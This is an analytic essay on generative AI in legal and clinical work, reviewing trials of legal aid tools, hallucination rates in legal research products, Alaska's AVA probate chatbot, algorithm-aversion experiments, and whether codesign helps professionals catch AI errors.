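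Many lawyers are also cautious about letting AI decide which documents are privileged. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises the supervising lawyer to understand how the tool works and where it fails, and to check what the vendor does with confidential data. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) predicted that language models would become common in privilege screening and issue analysis that year, without largely replacing established methods for deciding which documents to hand over.

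Courts have not yet settled how to judge the newer tools, so McQuillen and McCann (2026), in *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, recommend the older learning software when a party needs approval from a court or regulator. In the United States, a lawyer must certify that the search was reasonable, whichever tool the firm used.

Lawyers also use the new software to summarise documents and draft chronologies. Cameron points out that nobody has a comparable way to measure errors in this work, because there is no list of items marked relevant or irrelevant to check a chronology against.

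## Generative AI in law firms, courts and legal aid

It is unclear how much the coaching at Penda Health helped. A trial in American legal aid, which offers free help to people who can't afford a lawyer, came closer to isolating the effect of such support. Everyone had access to the same AI tools, and a randomly selected group also got help using them.

### Help with using the tools

Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, describe how 91 people tried paid AI tools for one to two months. The tools were OpenAI's GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel, and Gavel, which automates documents. Some participants also received examples from peers, office hours and individual assistance. Of this group, 88% reported positive effects from using AI, compared with 62% of the others, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*. If the two groups were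 equal in size and everyone answered, the 95% confidence interval for this 26-point gap would run from about 9 to 43 points.

The tools were the same, so the gap reflects active deployment rather than design. Talk Justice's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024), a podcast, describes some of the help. Bréyon Austin, who manages volunteer lawyers at a San Francisco civil rights group, knew nothing about the uses of AI until Kim trained the team. Kim then showed them how to use the tools at their legal clinic. Volunteers there have about an hour with each client, and researching local rules could take 20 minutes or more. Chien thinks people try a tool because a friend or colleague saved time with it, rather than because its makers recommend it.

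The trial's main weakness is that participants reported their own results. Someone whose clinic Kim had attended might not want to tell Kim that the tools were useless. 90% of participants reported higher productivity, but only about a quarter reported a medium or large increase. Chien and Kim did not compare the groups' errors. Participants limited the risk of errors by using AI mostly for summaries, preliminary research, translation and first drafts. To do this, they had to be free to choose their tasks but did not need a say in the tools' design.

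Chien says that about 75% of legal aid professionals are women, but women were only a third as likely as men to be using AI when the trial began. By the end, men and women reported similar results. An organisation that had asked its existing AI users to help design a tool would have recruited too many men for its workforce, and would have missed many people who later found the tools just as useful.

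Chien and Kim argue that legal aid lawyers could extend their services much further by directing the technology themselves than by using ready-made tools. Their trial did not test this argument for codesign.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that, in a trial outside the legal profession, a chatbot made caseworkers who advise people on public benefits 40% more accurate on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. The trial again compared using a tool with using none. Use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, which suggests that support needs to continue after launch.

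### Two kinds of tool in the hands of law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tools with each other and with using no AI. One was o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it searches legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds. Each of the 127 law students in the trial completed two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Working lawyers had advised on the assignments, which included a client email, a legal memo and a contract.

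LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives results from the paper's first draft. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* adds the number of invented items in work done without AI.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality (four of six assignments) | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved (five of six assignments) | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
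| Invented items, all assignments | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single document. In the published version, significant productivity gains ranged from 50% to 130%.

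If every student finished, each condition had 254 assignments. That is one invented item per 23 assignments with o1-preview, per 64 without AI and per 85 with Vincent. The counts are small, though. Even if o1-preview had no effect on invention, a gap at least as large as that between the 11 items with o1-preview and the 4 without AI would arise about 12% of the time. Retrieval probably reduces invention, but this trial alone is weak evidence that it does.

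Vincent also offered students prompts written by its vendor, selected according to the task and the documents they uploaded. A law firm might want to replace such centrally written prompts with its own. Schwarcz and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about whether the prompts helped, but suspected that any benefit would shrink as models got better at inferring context. The two tools differed in their models, sources and prompts, so the trial can't show how much any one of these contributed.

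A second trial from the University of Minnesota examined when law students should use AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that about 100 students first wrote a memo summarising the law, one group with AI and the other without. The students who had used AI also did better on the next tasks, which everyone did without it. At the end, everyone used AI to revise a memo, and weak memos improved while strong ones got worse.

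Because everyone revised with AI, the trial can't show how much of this last decline was due to the tool. Some memos score highly partly through luck or a generous marker, and they will tend to score lower the next time whatever the student does. The result alone therefore doesn't show that good lawyers should keep AI away from finished work.

### How often research tools were wrong

Vendors have presented retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations, the false statements and invented sources that language models can produce. LexisNexis, for instance, promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such promises on commercial products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it invented a case or misdescribed a real one.

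In a Stanford study, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, according to LawNext's *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024). GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%. Checking that a cited case exists isn't enough. In one of the errors, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*.

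Westlaw's tool hallucinated more partly because it gave longer answers. If each statement in an answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with six statements would contain an error 17% of the time, and one with twelve statements 31% of the time. Length alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between the two products. Lawyers could easily shorten the answers if they had a say in the configuration, much as Penda's clinicians got a one-paragraph summary by complaining about long answers, though a shorter answer might leave out something important.

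These error rates are now mainly of historical interest because both vendors have since released newer products. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared three legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers working without generative AI on about 200 research questions from law firms (*VLAIR*, 2025). Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score that also covered the quality of the sources and the presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The legal products' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, where they scored six points higher on average.

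LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) infers from these results that about one answer in five contains an error. This estimate is rough because markers could give partial credit. The results also can't show whether hallucinations have become rarer since 2024, because the two tests used different questions, products and definitions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that none of the market leaders took part. Vendors had to agree to be tested and could withdraw before publication, so those that expected to do badly could easily avoid having their results published.

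Vals AI gave the products each question as a plain prompt, without follow-up questions or the products' specialised workflows, so the test measured something close to default performance. Questions about the laws of all 50 states were difficult for every product, but Vals AI expects that a workflow built to search those laws would do much better on them.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system has one of the best-documented tools that court staff helped configure. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) is a chatbot that answers the public's questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz, helped lead the project. LawDroid, a company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, built the software, and the National Center for State Courts provided the first funding.

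*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (Perlo, 2026, NBC News) reports that the team building the chatbot, AVA, expected to finish in three months but needed more than 15. AVA was supposed to use only the courts' own material, but it went beyond it with every model the team tried. When someone asked where to find legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school. Early versions also expressed sympathy so often that testers found it tiresome, and the team removed most of the condolences. Marz had hoped AVA could do what staff at the courts' self-help centre do, but gave up that goal because some of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

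Staff tested AVA by asking it 91 questions, recording each answer and judging its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot to keep it closer to the approved content. After several rounds, the team shortened the list because marking all 91 answers each time took too much work. The shorter list had 15 questions according to *Court Leader's Advantage* (February 2026), a podcast for court managers, and 16 according to Perlo.

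The shorter list makes checking easier but much less informative. If AVA answered all 91 questions correctly, and they were a random sample of what people ask, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With 15 out of 15 correct, it could be as high as 18%. Marz told Perlo that AVA had to be 100% accurate, and neither list could establish that. LawDroid also adjusted AVA in response to these questions, so AVA may answer them better than new ones.

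AVA is cheap to run, at about 11 cents for 20 questions. The main expense is the time of the people who will have to keep checking it as companies replace the underlying models. Sharing a chatbot between states would spread that cost, but each state would still have to check it, because probate rules and forms differ.

The state released AVA in January 2026, according to the National Association for Court Management's notes on the same podcast episode (2026). Court staff had authority over what it covered and when it was ready, but they are not its main users, so AVA only partly fits the definition of codesign. Staff knew the law and the common questions, but they learned from testers that grieving people didn't want more condolences.

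Nobody has published a comparison of AVA with a general chatbot that has access to the same court documents, though the team could run one using its original 91 questions and some new ones.

### Intake and other legal aid tools

Legal aid groups have mostly been more cautious about release. Stanford Legal Design Lab describes how students spent two academic terms building a prototype AI agent for intake with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California. Intake means finding out whether a person qualifies for help and gathering the facts of the case. The agent was for tenants who faced eviction or lived in unsafe housing. The students planned to try it on sample data, then test its accuracy and safety with the society's staff before moving towards a limited pilot.

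Other student teams worked on tools to draft letters for a lawyer to review and to find defects in eviction notices. A missing or incorrect field on a notice can give a tenant a defence, and sometimes get the case dismissed. Local lawyers know which defects a court takes seriously. They can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes, but a family could lose its home if a defect is missed. None of the five student teams' tools was ready for wide release by summer 2026, according to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, so there are no error rates from ordinary use.

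Lone Star Legal Aid, a Texas organisation, has built two tools of its own, called Juris and LSLAsks. It is also setting up its own infrastructure to gain more control over its data and depend less on services that charge by use. Its staff have found that the work continues after a tool is launched, since somebody has to pay for the tool, secure it, evaluate it and train people to use it. A charity that can't do all this may be safer with a vendor's tool, even one that fits its work less well.

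### Errors that reached a court

Using a specialist product has not protected every lawyer from filing mistakes. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a lawyer who defended a filing by citing Lexis+ AI's reputation and "its explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The lawyer was later fined $3,500. LexisNexis has since changed its marketing to refer to reducing hallucinations instead of eliminating them.

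Newer products have not ended the problem. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court ruled in April 2026, and the lawyer appears to have used CoCounsel after its new version came out in August 2025.

These lawyers, who relied on a vendor's product, are hard to compare with the Alaskan team that spent over a year looking for mistakes, because AVA covers one area of law in one state, whereas a research tool has to answer almost any legal question. People also discover the tools' mistakes in different ways. Opponents check the citations in a brief, but if AVA misled someone about a probate form, the court might reject the form without anyone learning that a chatbot was responsible.

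A lawyer could also have avoided both problems by reading the cited cases, even without helping to design the tool. Codesign might make this checking more likely, for instance if a firm's lawyers chose to have the tool open each cited case beside the sentence that relies on it. Neither example tested such a feature.

### What a count of invented citations can show

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. According to LLRX, it had documented nearly 1,000 cases by February 2026, including those of people who represented themselves. Vals AI gave a figure of more than 370 in October 2025 but counted only legal practitioners, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the number of cases grew.

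Even an exact count would not give an error rate. The number of reported cases depends on three things:

reported cases = *F* × *e* × *d*,

where *F* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *e* is the share that reach a court with an invented citation, and *d* is the share of those that somebody detects and reports. Suppose that people prepare a million filings with AI in one year, that one in 1,000 contains an invented citation, and that courts report 10% of these. The database gains 100 cases. The next year people prepare four million filings, only one in 2,000 contains an invented citation, and courts report 25%. The database now gains 500 cases, even though the error rate has halved.

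Anyone using the database to judge codesign would face the same difficulty. For example, it might record 90 cases involving tools in their default configuration and ten involving tools that lawyers had configured. If lawyers used configured tools for only 5% of their AI-assisted filings, and courts detected errors from both kinds equally often, the configured tools would have about twice the error rate of the default ones, even though the case counts would make them look much safer.

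The count is still useful as a warning because it shows that invented citations often get past the people who should check them, and readers can learn from the individual cases what went wrong. But it leaves out the mistakes that lawyers caught before filing, which researchers would most need in order to study oversight. The database is also of little use for studying subtler errors, such as citing a real case for a rule it doesn't support.

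### Lawyers' configurations against vendors' defaults

No study from 2026 appears to compare a legal AI tool configured by lawyers with the same tool in its default state. The closest study, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), tests whether legal experts' knowledge improves a model's answers. Language models answered essay questions with no added material, with sample answers, or with both sample answers and statutes that experts had selected.

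Adding the statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but OpenAI's newer o3 improved only from 29.4 to 30.5. GPT-4o did poorly in every condition. The result for o3 fits the argument that better models need less help from experts, but it comes from only 21 answers per condition, so a difference of about one point means very little. In commercial law, o3's score fell by six points when it had the statutes.

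This test covers experts' knowledge but not commitment, since no lawyers used the answers. It may also overstate the value of experts' help in a law firm, because the experts could choose statutes to suit a known exam question. Lawyers who configure a tool must prepare it for questions that nobody has asked yet.

A legal organisation therefore has better evidence for helping its staff to use AI than for letting them design it. Chien and Kim's randomised comparison supports helping staff, though only through participants' own reports, while the evidence for involving them in design still consists of accounts of individual projects. A law firm could get better evidence fairly cheaply by running the same research questions through a vendor's default tool and a version configured by its own lawyers. If 10% of the questions were answered correctly only by the configured version and 3% only by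 the default, about 200 questions would be enough to detect the difference.

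## Whether having a say leads professionals to rely on AI at the right times

Legal aid staff who got help with AI tools felt better about the tools than colleagues who didn't. But a lawyer who thinks better of a tool may follow more of its good advice, more of its bad advice, or both.

### What extra trust does to errors

Suppose a tool's advice is right in a share *q* of cases, and extra trust leads professionals to accept a further share *t* of its advice, right and wrong alike. If the advice is yes-or-no, as in the example of the two teams, the error rate changes by

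(1 − *q*) × *t* − *q* × *t* = −*t* × (2*q* − 1).

If the tool is right 90% of the time and acceptance rises by ten percentage points, professionals make 80 fewer errors in 1,000 cases. They reject 90 fewer correct recommendations and accept ten more wrong ones. If the tool is right only 40% of the time, the same rise in acceptance leads to 20 more errors. In both cases, professionals catch fewer of the AI's mistakes and are no better at telling good advice from bad.

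The surest way for researchers to know which advice is wrong is to write it themselves. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, 12 of which used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Counting switched answers works for a yes-or-no diagnosis. For a quantity such as a dose, researchers can calculate the weight a clinician puts on the advice:

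weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A doctor who first chooses 10 mg, sees advice of 20 mg and settles on 16 mg has moved 60% of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.6. This brings the dose closer to the right one if that is 18 mg, but further away if it is 11 mg, so researchers need to know the correct dose to judge whether relying on the advice helped. Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

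Another approach is to compare trust with correctness case by case. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank three AI systems' answers to 315 written cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. A version of OpenAI's o3 that could search the literature and use other tools, with its steps visible to the physicians, ranked first in 49% of cases. The same model without tools ranked first in 32%, and the older GPT-4o in 19%. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as overreliance, and found some overreliance even when the steps were visible. This measure can overstate overreliance, since a wrong answer can rank first just because the other two were worse.

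### Adjusting a forecast

The best-known experiments on control gave people a small say over a model's output but none over its design. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict American high school students' results on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate predictions.

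In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles. The people who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately. In the second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47% chose the fixed model and about 70% chose the adjustable one, with little difference between a limit of ten percentiles and a limit of two. Moving a forecast by two percentiles can't add much knowledge to it, so people seem to have valued having some control more than the changes it let them make.

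Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, where 280 online participants predicted how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. Of the participants who were also shown charts of how the model worked, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sele and Chugunova (2024) found a less encouraging result in *Putting a human in the loop*. They gave the maths-test task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, and let them choose between advice from a model and equally accurate advice from another person. Participants who could adjust the advice chose the model somewhat more often and were more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41 for those who couldn't), but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were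 less likely to correct advice with large errors than advice with small ones, and when they did correct advice with large errors, they tended to change it less.

| Experiment | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model | Effect of control on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first | 32% | 76% | Better |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second | 47% | about 70% | Better |
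| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% | Better |
| Sele and Chugunova | 66% | 73% | Adjustments made it worse |

The difference in the last column probably comes from what people would have done without the model. Let *m* be the model's average error, *p* the average error of the alternative, and *h* the extra error that people's adjustments add. If control raises the share of people who use the model from *u*₀ to *u*₁, the average error falls by

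(*u*₁ − *u*₀) × (*p* − *m*) − *u*₁ × *h*.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as good as the model, so using the model more often brought no benefit, and the adjustments made the results worse. In the other experiments, the alternative was people's own guesses, which were much worse than the model's.

A third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 online workers, gives rough values for the formula. In the final round, people who used only their own predictions were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for people who used the model unchanged and 20.3 for people who adjusted it freely. Assuming everyone would use a model they could adjust freely, allowing this would reduce average error only if fewer than about two-thirds would otherwise have used the model unchanged. These people had chosen their own method, so the groups may have differed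 in other ways. People who could adjust the model by no more than ten percentiles were off by 17.9, about the same as those who used it unchanged, so limiting adjustments seems to avoid most of the harm.

By this reasoning, making staff more willing to use a tool can do little for a clinic where they already follow most of its advice. Penda had more to gain because its clinicians rejected a good deal of sound advice in red alerts.

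The formula is too pessimistic about professionals' adjustments, because the participants had no information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information the model lacks. Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency may be an example. In an experiment there, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that the share of cases completed on time fell by five percentage points when an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts. The value of *h* would be negative there, because the managers' discretion produced better results than the algorithm.

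### A say in how the model works

Choosing how to build a model is closer to codesign than adjusting its forecasts is. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a different paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared these two kinds of control with workers on two online platforms. Some participants could decide how to use the model's predictions (control over the output). Others could choose the algorithm that developers would train or the facts it would use (control over the process). Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the facts did not. Having both output and process control increased use no more than having one. They only partly replicated the earlier findings on adjusting forecasts. An earlier version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, concludes that involving users in the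 process does not always make them rely on the model more.

Clinicians contribute a lot of their knowledge by helping to choose which facts a tool uses, for example when they warn that a reading is unreliable. If the result on choosing facts also holds for clinicians, the contribution that most improves a tool may do little for their commitment to it. It may not hold, because an online worker has no special reason to prefer one fact about a student to another, whereas a nurse may have spent months trying to get a reading excluded.

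In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested something similar on people doing their ordinary jobs. An algorithm advised workers at a Japanese vending machine business which drinks to stock. The workers had incentives to increase sales, but were generally reluctant to follow the advice. They mainly blamed the extra work, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). They became more willing to follow the advice once the algorithm took account of their own sales forecasts.

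This could mean that the workers felt more committed to the advice or that the advice had improved. It could also be partly arithmetic. Suppose a worker expects to sell 20 bottles of a new tea and the algorithm predicts 40. If the algorithm averages the two forecasts, it will predict 30, and the gap between its forecast and the worker's will halve without the worker changing their mind. A hospital that built doctors' hunches into a risk score would find that doctors agreed with the score more for the same reason, even if the hunches were wrong.

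The participants in these experiments were not clinicians or lawyers, who may differ from them in how strongly having a say affects them, as well as in what they know. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that experienced forecasters relied on an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Professionals may therefore benefit more from anything that makes them more willing to take advice. They may also make larger adjustments because they are more confident.

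### Clinicians' trust and clinicians' decisions

Clinicians often ask for tools that explain their advice, so codesign is likely to produce more explanations. In the summary of their review, Jackson and colleagues say that explanations increased clinicians' trust, including trust in incorrect advice, but their detailed results are more mixed. Trust or similar attitudes improved in four studies, worsened in three and did not change in three. Some of the decreases were welcome, because clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain wrong advice. But in three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Of the 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened it.

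Knowing more about AI in general did not help much either. Teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and in the few studies that examined clinicians' knowledge of AI, that knowledge either made no difference to their decisions or was associated with worse ones. In two studies, experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong advice, which suggests that medical expertise may matter more than knowledge of AI. The review identified four commonly studied influences on how well clinicians work with AI, and participation in design was not one of them. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

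*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes six years of development and pilot use, with senior specialists, of AICare, a tool for kidney and pregnancy care in China. The clinicians rejected a single risk score because it left out how the illness had developed, so the developers chose a type of model that could show a patient's risk changing over time. This gave the clinicians more influence over the model itself than clinicians usually get.

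Sixteen clinicians then worked through cases with and without AICare. With it, they were more confident in their diagnoses (*p* = .018) and reported less mental effort (*p* = .023), but their accuracy was about the same. A *p*-value of .018 means that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the tool had no effect on confidence. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

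More confidence isn't necessarily bad, even if accuracy stays the same. Clinicians who are right 80% of the time but only 65% sure would be better calibrated at 75%. If they were already 80% sure, a rise to 90% would make them overconfident. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy over many cases. Senior clinicians questioned AICare more actively than junior ones and took slightly longer over their cases. That is encouraging, since senior clinicians had shaped the tool, but the study compared clinicians by experience, not by whether they had helped design it.

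A larger trial, by Everett and colleagues, suggests that AI advice can raise doctors' confidence far more often than it improves their performance. The 70 doctors used a customised GPT-4 and did about equally well overall whether they or the AI went first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When doctors went first, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. Yet nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses.

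Much of that confidence may have been justified, because a doctor who is right has good reason to feel surer when a second opinion agrees. But the AI's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the AI was apparently repeating some of the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first.

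Showing the AI's view first avoids this echo but exposes doctors to a similar influence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in a simulated task. Wrong advice from the AI affected their judgements more when they saw it before deciding. The best order may therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong. The doctors' opinions would not have helped anyone choose an order, because 96% of those who saw the AI's view first enjoyed working with the tool, as did 98% of those who saw it second.

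Everett and colleagues credit the customised design for the improvement in diagnosis, because Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary model. But the doctors in the two trials differed. In Goh's trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's. Even if the custom version was better, the doctors who used it did not need to help design it, because the researchers wrote its instructions.

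Clinicians may also ask for features that make errors harder to spot. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use language models on difficult cases. The clinicians mostly looked things up or sought confirmation, often picking out one supporting detail and moving on. They thought more critically when a display set out the AI's reasoning, or when they had to write the AI a formal note as if consulting a specialist. They also disliked the language of probability. A team that followed this preference would remove a cue to when the AI's answer is uncertain. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but that clinicians did worse when that certainty was very high.

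### Whether people overrate tools they helped to make

People who helped design a tool may judge it too kindly, because they remember the faults they fixed and the reasons for each setting, and because criticism of the tool is partly criticism of their own work. If so, they will probably accept more of its wrong advice than colleagues who use it but didn't help design it. On the other hand, designing a tool may teach people where it fails. In that case, they will probably accept less wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

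The closest experimental evidence that having a say leads people to overrate a model is Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment. In the first round, one group had to use the model's predictions unchanged and another could adjust them. The second group later had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them handed the next round over to it entirely, compared with 12% of the first group. But the model was more accurate than most people's own predictions, so this higher opinion was largely deserved. The first group had also made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had not found out how inaccurate they were.

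Sele and Chugunova's results are more worrying, because control made participants more confident even though their corrections made the predictions worse. However, the participants had not built anything and never learned which of their predictions were wrong. *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, describes schools that had full discretion over a model and came to use it almost unchanged. The schools may have learned that their changes didn't help, or they may have stopped checking the model's output.

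On the opposing view, people who help design a tool need to learn which cases it gets wrong, not just that it makes mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues had found in earlier work that people who saw an algorithm err often abandoned it, even when it was still better than they were. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of these errors are among 150 patients whose readings staff entered late. A nurse who knows this can reject the advice for those 150 patients, which catches 60 errors but also discards 90 correct recommendations. A nurse who knows only that the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and rejects 150 recommendations at random, will catch about 15 errors and discard about 135 correct recommendations.

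Knowing the model's faults is an advantage, but good codesign tends to reduce it. If the nurse tells the developers about late readings, they should fix the model. The errors left at launch are mostly ones that nobody on the team foresaw, and the nurse is no better prepared for those than anyone else. What the nurse learned stays useful when the developers know about a fault but can't fix it, for instance because the software can't detect that a patient refused a test. That knowledge can go out of date when the vendor updates the model.

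The evidence gives somewhat more support, though only indirectly, to the view that having a say leads professionals to overrate AI tools than to the view that it helps them judge those tools. In experiments, having some control fairly consistently made people readier to use a model, and sometimes more confident, but there is much less evidence that it made them better at spotting wrong advice. Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers who adjusted a model's output. The studies of clinicians did not compare designers with non-designers, and almost none of the research involved lawyers. These findings do not show that codesigners overtrust their tools, or that a little extra trust would always be harmful in professionals who now reject too much good advice.

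A hospital or law firm could test this directly with a fairly small experiment. It could let a random half of its volunteers help design a tool, then test everyone on cases that include some wrong advice. If responses were independent, about 384 responses to wrong advice in each group would be enough to detect a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50%. If each person saw 20 pieces of wrong advice and responses from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 56 people per group. Half of the wrong advice should come from faults that the design team had discussed and half from faults it had never seen. If the designers had only learned the tool's known weaknesses, they would do better than their colleagues only on the faults they had discussed.

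## Who catches AI errors, and who answers for them

A nurse or lawyer who trusts a tool exactly as much as it deserves can still miss its mistakes. To catch one, a professional has to check the output, have something to compare it with, recognise that it is wrong and then reject it. Let *a* be the share of wrong outputs that someone checks, *b* the share of those that the available information could expose, *s* the share of those that the person recognises as wrong, and *r* the share of recognised errors that the person rejects. The share of errors caught is then

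*a* × *b* × *s* × *r*.

If these shares are 50%, 80%, 70% and 90%, professionals catch about 25% of the errors. Complete freedom to reject advice would raise this only to 28%, whereas checking 90% of outputs would raise it to 45%. A right to override advice therefore helps little when professionals seldom check the outputs.

### What professionals need

Codesign can help with each of the things a professional needs to catch an error, but none of them depends on design alone.

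| Need | What codesign can add | What depends on staffing and management |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Fewer false alarms and shorter answers | Enough staff, and deadlines that allow for checking |
| Independent information | The original record or court case beside the AI's output | Access to other records, and a second reader for risky decisions |
| Skill | Knowledge of faults the design team found | Training, and regular practice without the tool |
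| Authority to refuse | A simple way to override, and a say in the rules | No punishment for a reasonable override |
| A reason to look | Warnings about doubtful cases | Audits, and feedback on errors that staff missed |

A lawyer who cites 30 cases and takes four minutes to check each one needs two hours. Software that opens every case at the right page might halve that, and lawyers are well placed to ask for it, but the partner who sets the deadline decides whether the lawyer gets the remaining hour. Whether a person checking an AI's output has information independent of it depends partly on what the software displays. A doctor who reads only an AI summary of a patient's record can't notice an allergy that the summary leaves out.

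The motivation to check AI outputs is probably the hardest part of oversight to maintain, and it gets harder as models improve. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a nurse sees 20 outputs a shift, the nurse will see one error every 50 shifts on average, and checking will seem pointless on nearly all the others.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Professionals who have been taught that language models make mistakes can still miss them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3%, compared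 with 84.9% for doctors who had unaltered suggestions. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably larger among doctors who saw the errors.

Overreliance explains only part of this difference. The trial compared good advice with partly wrong advice and had no group without AI, so the difference also includes the help that doctors lost when the advice was wrong, even if they spotted the error and ignored it. For example, if doctors would have scored 75% on the altered cases without AI, 85% with good advice and 57% with wrong advice, 10 of the 28 points would be lost help and 18 would be harm from believing the AI.

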